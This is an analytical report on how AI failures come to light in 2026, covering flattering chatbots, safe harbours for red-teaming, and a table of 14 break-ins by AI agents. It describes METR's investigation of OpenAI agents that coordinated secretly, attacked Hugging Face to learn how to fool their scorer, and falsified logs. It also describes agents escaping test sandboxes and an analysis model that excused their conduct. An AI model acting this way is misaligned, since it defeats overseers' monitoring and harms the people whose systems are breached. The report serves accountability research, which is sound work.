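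Users also complain mostly about what annoys them. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was still too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and it again became the default for hundreds of millions of people. Some of the people most at risk from a flattering chatbot had been delighted with it. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails were early signs of a serious problem, but they weren't complaints. The Times eventually found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died.

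OpenAI's investigators had been searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. The company began to look for distress after outsiders had given it reason to. It analysed a sample after releasing a less flattering model in August, and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, which the Times put at 560,000 people. Journalists and families could show what had happened in particular cases, but only OpenAI could estimate how many such cases there were.

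### If only staff had used these models

Employees would probably have reported the flattery, since some noticed it in testing. But the managers who preferred the favourable figures in April could have overruled them again. Employees who used the model mainly for work might never have seen how it treated someone in distress.

Employees would have noticed some of the 2025 Claude bugs more easily than others. They could hardly have overlooked Thai characters in an English answer. Misrouting that affected 0.8% of requests would have been much easier to dismiss as bad luck, particularly with far fewer people to compare notes. The word-selection bug might have lasted longest. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and found signs of it in Opus 3, and staff with access to newer models had less reason to use these older ones.

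Anthropic's staff were using Claude Code, but they initially missed the memory bug and the damage from the short-message instruction. However, Anthropic also saw the excessive caution of November in its own work. Internal users can therefore catch frequent and obvious faults, but they are less dependable when their software differs from everyone else's or when a fault appears only under particular conditions.

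The public would have been less likely to hear about these faults without user reports. Both companies published their explanations after users had complained in public, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it didn't typically share so much technical detail about its infrastructure.

### Researchers who test without permission

Outside researchers can look for faults that ordinary users would never encounter, partly by red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that the terms of popular systems prohibited much of this research. They knew of researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest work. Midjourney, an image-generation company, repeatedly suspended an artist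 who was investigating whether its system plagiarised. Longpre and colleagues also heard that some researchers chose less sensitive topics or shared results only with close contacts. They admit that their evidence came from informal discussions and left out anyone whom the rules had deterred altogether.

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith, follow its rules for disclosing flaws and respect users' privacy. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would offer an appeal if it did. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were at the time under their own policies. Criminals could pose as researchers, but Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what people had done, so anyone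 who broke the law or the disclosure rules would lose it. This works better for lawsuits than for accounts, because a company often has to decide whether to suspend someone before it knows what that person intends. They therefore suggest that universities or other independent bodies approve researchers in advance.

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea in March 2024. OpenAI had already seen a draft of the proposal and extended its protection for security research to "academic model safety research", though the exact scope remained unclear. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a Stanford HAI brief from February 2025, argued that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. But it relied on the same review of seven companies, so it is weak evidence about what had changed in the intervening year.

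SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers, had launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it promise to take no legal action over good-faith testing, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support researchers if someone else pursues a claim against them. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the safe harbour builds on a US Justice Department policy that protects good-faith security research. Standard terms should reduce the uncertainty that Longpre and colleagues described, but they protect a researcher only where the developer has adopted them. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* notes that they also apply only to systems the adopting organisation owns or controls.

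Longpre and colleagues designed their safe harbour for publicly released models, so it would not open unreleased ones to researchers.

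## AI agents' break-ins in 2026: who noticed and who told the public

In 2026, agents running on some unreleased AI models broke into other people's systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all had such incidents, most during training or cybersecurity tests. Customers took no part in those runs, so the public could learn of a break-in only from the developer, a contractor, the victim or someone who found traces of it.

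The table lists 14 incidents in the order they became public. The disclosure lag starts with the first known activity, and a public report counts even if it didn't name the developer. The table includes a few failed attempts and cases of misuse of open websites, because someone still had to notice them and tell the public.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | Who told the public first | Lag | What prompted the disclosure |
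|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, a software registry | May | RubyGems | RubyGems and the security press, May | Probably days | The victim's response |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, later OpenAI | Hugging Face, 16 July | 5 days | The victim's response |
| Three organisations (Claude) | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | 13–17 weeks | Log review after OpenAI's announcement |
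| Unnamed company (Meta's Muse Spark 1.1) | Undated | Unclear | Press, 5 August | Unknown | Inside sources |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | 25–28 July | The institute | The institute, by 5 August | Up to 11 days | The institute's own findings |
| A real website (OpenAI model, outside test) | Undated | Unclear | OpenAI, 5 August | Unknown | Probably others' disclosures |
| OpenAI's own research systems | From 26 June | OpenAI, 27 June | OpenAI, 5 August | 40 days | Inquiry into the Hugging Face attack |
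| DseWiki, a German wiki (OpenAI) | From 24 May | A moderator, 2 June | Researchers and Reuters, 4 September | 103 days | Researchers' search, inside sources |
| Three companies (Gemini) | May | Google, by July | Press, 18 September | 16–20 weeks | A newspaper's inquiry |
| Australian Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | OpenAI, August | OpenAI told the government, 10 September | 84 days to the government | OpenAI's report to the government |
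| Wikimedia sites (OpenAI) | From 12 May | Wikimedia Foundation | Wikimedia Foundation, by 7 October | About 21 weeks | The German wiki report |
| US visa application form (Anthropic) | Undated | Anthropic | Anthropic, 9 October | Unknown | Unclear |
| Epoch AI's website (Gemini agents run by Trajectory Labs) | 20 October | Epoch AI | Epoch AI and Trajectory Labs, by 16 November | Up to 27 days | The victim's response |
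| Email-copying scripts, never run (OpenAI) | Some weeks before disclosure | OpenAI | OpenAI, 18 November | Some weeks | OpenAI's own safety report |

Developers told the public first in five of these cases, and in the Medicare case OpenAI told the government. Victims were first in four, once together with the company running the agents. Reporters and outside researchers were first in three, and a public body was first in one.

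### Slow to look or slow to tell

The Claude and Gemini breaches both took roughly four months to become public, but for nearly opposite reasons. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its logs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found six in which Claude broke into the systems of three organisations. It notified its testing partner and began contacting the victims on 27 July, and published its findings on 30 July. The earliest breach had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, but Anthropic made it public within six days of finding it. The company disclosed a fourth case in September.

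Anthropic said that neither it nor Irregular, the company running these tests, had known the test machines were connected to the internet. It conceded that both could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly and that monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped. This account is believable but unflattering, since a search that took about a day found evidence that had been in the logs since April. Anthropic calls the review proactive, which is fair in that no victim had complained, but a competitor's failure prompted it.

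Google was slow to tell the public about Gemini's break-ins. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of these incidents, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran. Google knew by July but confirmed the hacks only on 18 September, after the newspaper contacted it. Google said it hadn't thought the hacks worth disclosing because Gemini did the companies no harm and stopped each time it identified its target as real.

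This argument has some merit, because a model that stops is less alarming than one that carries on, and publishing every trivial lapse would make the serious ones harder to notice. But Gemini had already got into protected systems at three real companies before it stopped, and Google was judging the seriousness of its own failure. One of the three Claude models also stopped when it realised its target was real, and Anthropic still published that case.

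OpenAI was slow to notice and report a break-in by one of its agents in Australia. On 18 June, the agent got into a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, perhaps through the search of past runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack, and told the government on 10 September. According to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026), by the end of September Australia had opened a forensic investigation into an agent that had accessed non-public files and written files to an internal government server. This was apparently the same incident.

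Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered questions about the breach at a hearing in the Australian parliament in early October. According to a reporter whom Willison quotes, he said OpenAI had since added monitoring that would let staff intervene immediately and stop training if a model misused the internet. The new monitoring addresses the six weeks or more in which OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done, but it doesn't explain why the government didn't hear about the breach until between ten and 40 days after OpenAI found out.

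OpenAI noticed almost at once when agents compromised its own research systems. The takeover began on 26 June, a security tool raised an alert the next day, and staff took the affected server offline after a second alert on 5 July. On 6 July OpenAI told the maker of the server software about a flaw so that the maker could repair it. It described the episode publicly on 5 August at Black Hat, a security conference, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported. OpenAI's leaders missed the earlier warning signs while handling this episode. Nobody outside the company could have reported the takeover first.

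### One disclosure leads to another

Four of the disclosures came on or shortly before 5 August: Meta's, the UK institute's, OpenAI's talk at Black Hat, and an OpenAI post about one of its models, which had attacked a real website during a test conducted by Irregular. A company that discloses after its rivals attracts less attention. It also has more reason to expect exposure, because reporters and researchers are already asking questions. Both factors make disclosure the better choice in the simple model of the first section. The clustering is also partly due to Black Hat, which took place that week.

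Irregular had run tests for all four developers. On 5 August it told Reuters that there were "no current open issues", but Google's three hacks stayed private for another six weeks. Irregular may have been referring only to the faulty test set-up, and it may have owed its clients confidentiality. Still, because it worked for all four, it was well placed to see that they shared a problem, while the public learned about each client separately.

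The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a failure in its own testing. From 25 to 28 July, it ran AI agents 122 times on two cybersecurity challenges and deliberately gave them internet access. It found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a few involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI said the unsanctioned attempts had failed and it knew of no real-world harm. It published a technical paper about a week after the last run.

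In the most serious of these cases, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project. An outsider at the project also noticed, and warned publicly that the code contained malware. That person could protect the project but had no way to find the other 18 instances.

AISI has no product to sell and no investors to reassure, which probably made publication easier. The paper was still embarrassing, because AISI had chosen the risky set-up itself. Several companies were making similar admissions at the time, so this one case can't show how public bodies behave when nobody else is admitting failures.

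### What victims could recognise

Hugging Face was unusually well equipped to notice an attack. It uses AI models to sort through security signals, and correlations between those signals revealed the intrusion. When its staff tried to analyse the attacker's actions with leading commercial models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. A smaller company might have lacked both the detection system and a substitute model.

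OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI staff to a misbehaving evaluation, but they did not connect it to the attack. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the attack, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own evidence.

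OpenAI can explain the five days between the two announcements simply, because for the first four it didn't know that its agents were responsible, and it went public the day after it found out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, treats the week of ignorance after the attack as the more serious failure, and OpenAI accepts that earlier signals could have led it to respond sooner. It is harder for outsiders to judge how those signals went unheeded, because the earliest dated from May and, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, the outside investigators OpenAI invited in concentrated on 7 to 13 July.

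Claude's victims were more typical, perhaps. Anthropic reached two of the three before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

Other victims noticed a problem but could not identify its cause. On 2 June, a moderator of DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, found strange edits and began removing them as spam. The edits were messages between OpenAI's agents, which were using the wiki to share answers and ways to cheat on their tasks. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made more than 15,000 edits and that roughly half of the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. The names strongly suggested a link to OpenAI, but anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher", and only OpenAI had the logs that could confirm the link.

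RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language, seems to have had a similar experience. In May, Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* described an attack without mentioning OpenAI. In September, three of the researchers who had investigated DseWiki published a report attributing a May attack on RubyGems to OpenAI's agents. If these are the same attack, as seems likely, the public knew about it within days but learned whose agents were suspected only about four months later.

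The disclosure lag can therefore be short while the public still waits a long time to learn the developer's name. Even Hugging Face's lag grows from five days to ten if it is measured until the public knew who was responsible. Victims' lags also look short partly because victims that did not notice a break-in have no lag to count.

Victims are not always adversaries of the developer. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", The Record reported, and OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a programme for trusted security users. Hugging Face still published a detailed technical account in late July, about a month before OpenAI published its own. Forlini found OpenAI's account notably less technical and noted that it omitted the exact instructions given to the agents.

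### Reporters and the people who talk to them

Journalists discovered none of the 14 incidents on their own, relying instead on sources who already knew and, in one case, on researchers who had done the searching. Mann broke the news about Meta in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, published in the technology publication The Information, citing people familiar with the matter. One of them said that Muse Spark 1.1 had changed the victim's internal systems.

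Meta then confirmed the breach. Fortune (2026) also credits The Information with reporting it first, so Meta, unlike Anthropic, did not announce its breach voluntarily. In Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blames a configuration error by Irregular and says it is investigating, but does not say when the breach happened or why it had not disclosed it earlier. When NPR (2026) asked what the model had done, Meta wouldn't give further details.

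The report in The Information prompted a letter to Meta within two days. On 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta for much of the missing information, including when it had detected the breach and when it had told the victim. The senator also asked whether Meta's models had gained unauthorised access before and, if so, why Meta hadn't disclosed it. Neither a reporter nor a single senator writing a letter can compel Meta to answer.

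Reporting the DseWiki story took both outside research and inside sources. After the Hugging Face attack, a group of independent researchers called the Nightingale collective looked for other AI agents on the open internet. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of old website such agents might write to, and then searched for examples. They could read what the agents had written and see that activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, so they inferred that OpenAI's staff had probably discovered the agents and shut them down.

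Reuters relied on insiders to learn what OpenAI knew. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) quotes the Reuters report that company officials had known for weeks and kept the incident quiet. Four people told Reuters that attempts to widen the investigation had met resistance inside OpenAI, including from legal advisers. OpenAI replied that it was false that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Willison calls this denial narrow, and it is, because it doesn't address resistance from anyone else or the decision not to tell the public.

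OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. It said the agents' conduct resembled misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such cases. There was indeed no standard, and OpenAI published its own framework later that month. But a company doesn't need a standard to tell a wiki's owner or the public that its agents have been using the site.

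Willison couldn't see why OpenAI would hide something when the evidence was on public websites. One possible answer is that the evidence had been there since May without any outsider recognising it. On 28 July OpenAI had said it had found no other activity at the "level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack. If it already knew about DseWiki, that statement could still have been true, since filling an open wiki with cheating tips is less serious than breaking into a company, but few readers would have guessed from it that such a thing had happened.

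Nolan reports that US Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack to ask about similar cases, and that Ryan said the company had refused to answer. The European Commission had received an incident report about the wiki but wouldn't say when, so it may have known about that incident while the representatives were still asking.

After publication, other people also knew where to look. Volunteers kept finding more sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Within days, Fortune (2026) had reported on 12 of them. One of the original researchers told Fortune that the new traces came from before and after the period the group had studied. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, then searched its own sites and found edits by OpenAI's agents, heavy traffic and some unsuccessful attempts to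 exploit a note-taking tool.

Reporters sometimes add details to a developer's disclosure. On 9 October Anthropic described its agents' activity on several websites without naming the sites. The New York Times, which Willison quotes, learned from two sources that the agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department processed none. Reporters also give third parties a chance to reply. Hugging Face's account of the July attack mentioned a provider whose service the agents had used, but didn't name it. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that provider, Modal, said its platform had not been compromised.

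### Incidents since October

In the Epoch AI case, one company ran the agents and another had made the model. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian account based on a report by the security site BleepingComputer, says that Trajectory Labs gave its agents an impossible task to see how far they would go. They had to obtain answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and were told never to give up. On 20 October about 40 of them began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation.

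Epoch noticed the intrusion and set up a channel for the agents to write to its staff, which received 487 messages in three hours. Even with this chance to question the agents, Epoch could not independently confirm which model they were running on, and relied on Trajectory Labs to identify it as Gemini 4 Argon. Google's monitoring of its internal runs would not have helped, because another company was running the agents.

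OpenAI's disclosure of 18 November is the clearest example of a developer reporting something no outsider could have known. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes an agent that wrote scripts intended to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, so there was no victim and no trace outside the company. OpenAI said the behaviour might be connected with training meant to make models resist hidden instructions, but that it was not sure.

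Developers' employees also notice failures. Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* cites a Reuters review of more than 24 internal posts in which Meta staff described things that Muse, the company's AI agent, had done unprompted. One employee complained that it had read private messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Meta called these isolated incidents. Staff had shared their complaints with colleagues, and the public heard about them only because Reuters saw the posts.

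According to the same article, NewCore, an xAI customer that sells security for AI agents, said that two of xAI's Grok Bot agents had made 31 attempts in five days to reach applications on NewCore employees' accounts. None of the attempts gave the agents access to any data. NewCore had a commercial reason to publicise them.

### What lawsuits do to the incentive

By November a dozen states were suing OpenAI over its alleged lack of safety measures. California's complaint, filed on 17 November, refers to the Hugging Face attack and seeks civil penalties. Such cases may make developers more careful with their agents but also less willing to disclose break-ins.

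In the first section's example with one unblocked reviewer, exposure harms the company twice as much as disclosure and has a 0.56 chance of happening. If disclosure does 1 unit of harm, silence does 1.12 on average, so the company discloses. Now suppose a lawsuit adds 1 unit of harm however the incident becomes public. Disclosure then does 2 units of harm and silence does 0.56 × 3, or 1.68, on average, so the company keeps quiet. To encourage disclosure, the penalty has to be sufficiently larger for a company that concealed the incident. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public as well as lacking safeguards, so its case is partly about concealment.

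### Incidents that remain undisclosed

In 12 of the 14 cases, the agents' activity reached somebody outside the developer. The two exceptions are the takeover of OpenAI's own research systems and the email scripts, both of which OpenAI disclosed. The list of cases doesn't show whether OpenAI is fairly open about its internal failures or the public hears only about the ones it chooses to publish.

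Some known incidents are not on the list. In its July statement, OpenAI said its models had used exposed credentials to enter a few accounts during other evaluations, but it didn't name the services. It said it would notify their owners, who may or may not tell anyone else.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. In principle, the same method could estimate the number of undisclosed incidents. If a developer found 12 misused websites in its logs and outside researchers found ten, with six on both lists, the total would be about 12 × 10 ÷ 6, or 20. These numbers are invented, and the real calculation isn't possible while developers keep their lists private. The searches would also have to be independent, but in practice groups use earlier discoveries to decide where to look, and everyone tends to find the agents that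 left the most obvious traces.

The shorter lags of the autumn are weak evidence that disclosure is getting faster, because a list compiled in late November can include an October incident only if it became public within about two months. A break-in on 20 October that took as long to emerge as Gemini's did would become public in February or March 2027.

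## METR and Redwood's investigation inside OpenAI

On 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company agreed to let three outsiders read the agents' logs. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. METR published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the same day OpenAI published its own technical report.

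The public already knew about the attack. The investigators' job was to examine what the agents had done and why, using evidence that victims and reporters had never had. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had just called for inquiries of this kind, citing incidents at several companies. METR wanted developers to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers. These investigations would cover the motives behind the misconduct and how training and deployment had produced those motives. OpenAI agreed to an investigation of the motives but not of how they arose.

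### The terms of access

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. They had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI added the last question, which was reasonable but also the most likely of the seven to shift some of the blame elsewhere.

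METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the logs, which it valued at about $400,000. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data. They also questioned nine of the company's researchers in some depth.

METR and Redwood could not run the model behind most of the attack. According to METR, about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI called a "highly-persistent internal model", and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it kept the investigators from testing whether the agents would have behaved better with a solvable task or a firmer instruction. The logs only show how the agents behaved when they had an impossible task and a way to reach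 one another.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information from the published report, but it agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It also limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought in the public version. Their private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others.

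The agreement excluded a good deal:

- whether the misconduct was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it;
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how far the security breach extended;
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and of its planned repairs;
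- the agents' misconduct in May, and their compromise of OpenAI's systems after 13 July;
- whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face;
- the accuracy of OpenAI's technical report, which the investigators did not see before publication.

OpenAI set the period for the inquiry as the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. For the first 11 days, the investigators saw one transcript and none of the messages the agents had exchanged. OpenAI told them that it had moved to a fresh copy of the affected software on 6 July, which erased the messages, and that the missing days contained no critical steps. But OpenAI's own report says that it preserved the compromised system's storage, so the earlier messages may still exist. They seem worth reading, because the agent in the one transcript came across a message board that other agents were already using.

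### How the return visits changed the evidence

For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These transcripts could show how the attackers worked, but they were little help in estimating how many agents stayed out of the attack, because the search would have missed most of those agents. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts.

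The investigators then checked whether this larger set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good check, because if a tenth of the messages had come from agents missing from the data, about ten of the 100 would have had no identifiable author. But because it samples messages, it cannot show how many missing agents took part in the attack without writing any.

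More data also helped the investigators correct mistakes. Until the third visit, they thought a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent. One investigator later wrote that they had discovered the agents' efforts to tamper with their own logs only on the second-to-last day. If the inquiry had ended on 31 July as planned, the public might never have heard of the tampering efforts.

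### What the agents were doing, and why

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, but METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in less than a week. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly. Their reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned task.

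The transcripts also let the investigators trace which agents had influenced others. An agent that had concluded its own task was impossible opened the board with a request for help. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself, received the first agent's notes and took over the research. While active, it issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this agent. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk because the results would help the others. Hugging Face could not see any of this.

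Most early accounts assumed that the agents' goal was to get the answers to their test. In July The Decoder described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions, and one of the investigators later wrote that she had believed the same before she saw the logs. Based on the logs, she and her colleagues came to a different explanation.

The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to attack a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked in that way, so many agents had a task they could not complete. Within hours of the first messages on the board, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing it. But they had read the published ExploitGym paper and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong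 method. They therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to find clues, such as records of other AI runs on the same kind of test.

As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never enabled the check that the agents treated as a risk, so an agent could have submitted its flag and passed.

The strongest support for this explanation is that the agents could already produce the flags about two days before the attack began, so they had little need to steal them. This evidence doesn't depend on interpreting the agents' reasoning. Different agents may still have wanted different things, and a record of someone else's run might contain both a solution and a clue to the scoring. METR says only that learning about the scorer seemed to be the primary motive.

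The difference affects what a developer should do next. A developer that accepts METR's explanation has to protect the checking itself, including the logs its monitors rely on. Guarding the answers better would help if agents were trying to get them, but it would not have helped here, because these agents were trying to look honest to whatever checked their work.

### OpenAI's account of the same events

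OpenAI's report describes the agents' conduct more mildly, as "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations". It says the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to their tasks. This isn't false, but many of the agents had already decided that their tasks could not be solved and were looking for a way to appear to have solved them.

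| | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 91 pages | 37 pages |
| Period | Mainly 7 to 13 July | From 8 May to the response in July |
| Main subject | What the agents did together and why | How they escaped, what they reached, what OpenAI will change |
| Agents' purpose | Mainly to learn how to deceive the scorer | To solve their assigned tasks |
| Agents' reasoning | Up to 30 verbatim extracts, others paraphrased | Almost nothing verbatim |

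The page counts come from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The remark about verbatim reasoning comes from *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on both reports that also criticizes OpenAI's for including no reasoning from the company's employees. Readers therefore learned more of what the agents wrote from the three outside investigators, who had a quota, than from OpenAI, which had all the logs.

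OpenAI's report is the better source on how the trouble began and what damage it caused. It traces the trouble to 8 May, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. Four days later, another agent left a note asking whether anybody had a missing file, and a message board grew out of such notes. The report also describes the damage in July, when agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The investigators concentrated on the agents' behaviour and relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some of these technical details.

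The two accounts also differ in small ways that a reader of only one would miss. OpenAI says that on 10 July an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials, while METR mentions two working ones. Both figures may be correct, but anyone checking either account can now ask about the difference.

OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work for its own report, so agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones. Their disagreement over the agents' purpose is probably more informative.

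Neither report settles why these models were so ready to cooperate, but there are two clues. OpenAI says that an earlier unintended board and internet access were available when it trained the research agents that created the July board. Those agents could have learned then that looking for other agents is useful. An OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that in some cases agents had been trained to collaborate. The investigators couldn't pursue this, because the effects of training were outside their scope. Their report notes that, to protect its intellectual property, OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model.

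### Two reasons to distrust a log

About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. Every instance the investigators recognised was a small, obvious test, and when the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer rather than people, though people were also reading the transcripts. METR could not rule out subtler alterations, which might leave no sign. The investigators reasonably doubted that there were any, because they would also have expected to find some partly successful attempts, and they found none.

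The 7% figure is probably too low because the automated search behind it missed some cases, including one involving the agent that had opened the board. The estimated share of agents that had shown an interest in tampering depended even more on the definition. A narrow definition gave at least 20%, while earlier, looser ones, which included other kinds of interference with the scorer, gave about 50%.

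Another doubt was whether agents had changed the messages before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, by which time they had gained more control over its systems. The investigators thought this unlikely because they had seen agents try and fail to delete messages, and because the agents had little reason to delete them.

Falsified log entries are also a problem for self-monitoring, since a developer's monitor reads the same logs. In July the monitor would still have had plenty of evidence, because the agents often discussed cheating openly in their chains of thought and showed no sign of trying to disguise them.

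The other difficulty was the amount of text. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process language. If the average was 2 million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read all 1,300 transcripts once. The investigators had six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The model's safety filters interfered at first, as other models' filters had for Hugging Face, but OpenAI let the investigators use Sol without them.

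Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and it was a poor investigator. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. More worryingly, Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second Sol agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have made the conduct sound too serious, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

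The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They warned that its choice of anecdotes might make the agents look less deceptive than they were, or more impressive and better coordinated. Such errors would affect the message count less because it comes from searches for fixed text patterns, which need no judgement. The descriptions of how agents reasoned depend much more on which passages Sol picked out, although people read the extracts that appear in the report.

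This experience weakens the argument from March that OpenAI's models could monitor each other because agents focused only on their own tasks had no reason to protect one another. By July, agents were endangering their own tasks to help others, and a model of the same family was making excuses for them afterwards. Sol may have been echoing the text in front of it rather than trying to shield anyone, but its summary would still mislead a reader who relied on it.

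Online commenters asked whether METR had been free to use another company's model. OpenAI would presumably have hesitated to send a secret research model's reasoning to a competitor. Running a model with public weights on OpenAI's own machines would have avoided that problem, and comparing its summaries with Sol's might have shown where Sol was too lenient. That model would have needed to be capable enough to follow the transcripts, which people found hard to interpret.

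### Whether the investigation was independent

METR called the investigation independent in its title, and some readers rejected the word. One argued that no other industry would call an investigation independent when the company under investigation could remove material from the report and, if it disliked the result, refuse access next time. In this reader's view, OpenAI got credit for inviting outsiders without having to accept real scrutiny. Others objected to the small team, the narrow date range and the excluded questions. Several critics praised the work itself and blamed OpenAI for the conditions.

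The complaint about editorial control partly overstates OpenAI's formal power. METR describes a right to remove non-public information, which is narrower than a right to approve or block the whole report. In practice the difference was small, because nearly everything new in the report was non-public until METR published it. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of those changes may have been improvements, but outsiders can't tell because only the final version is public.

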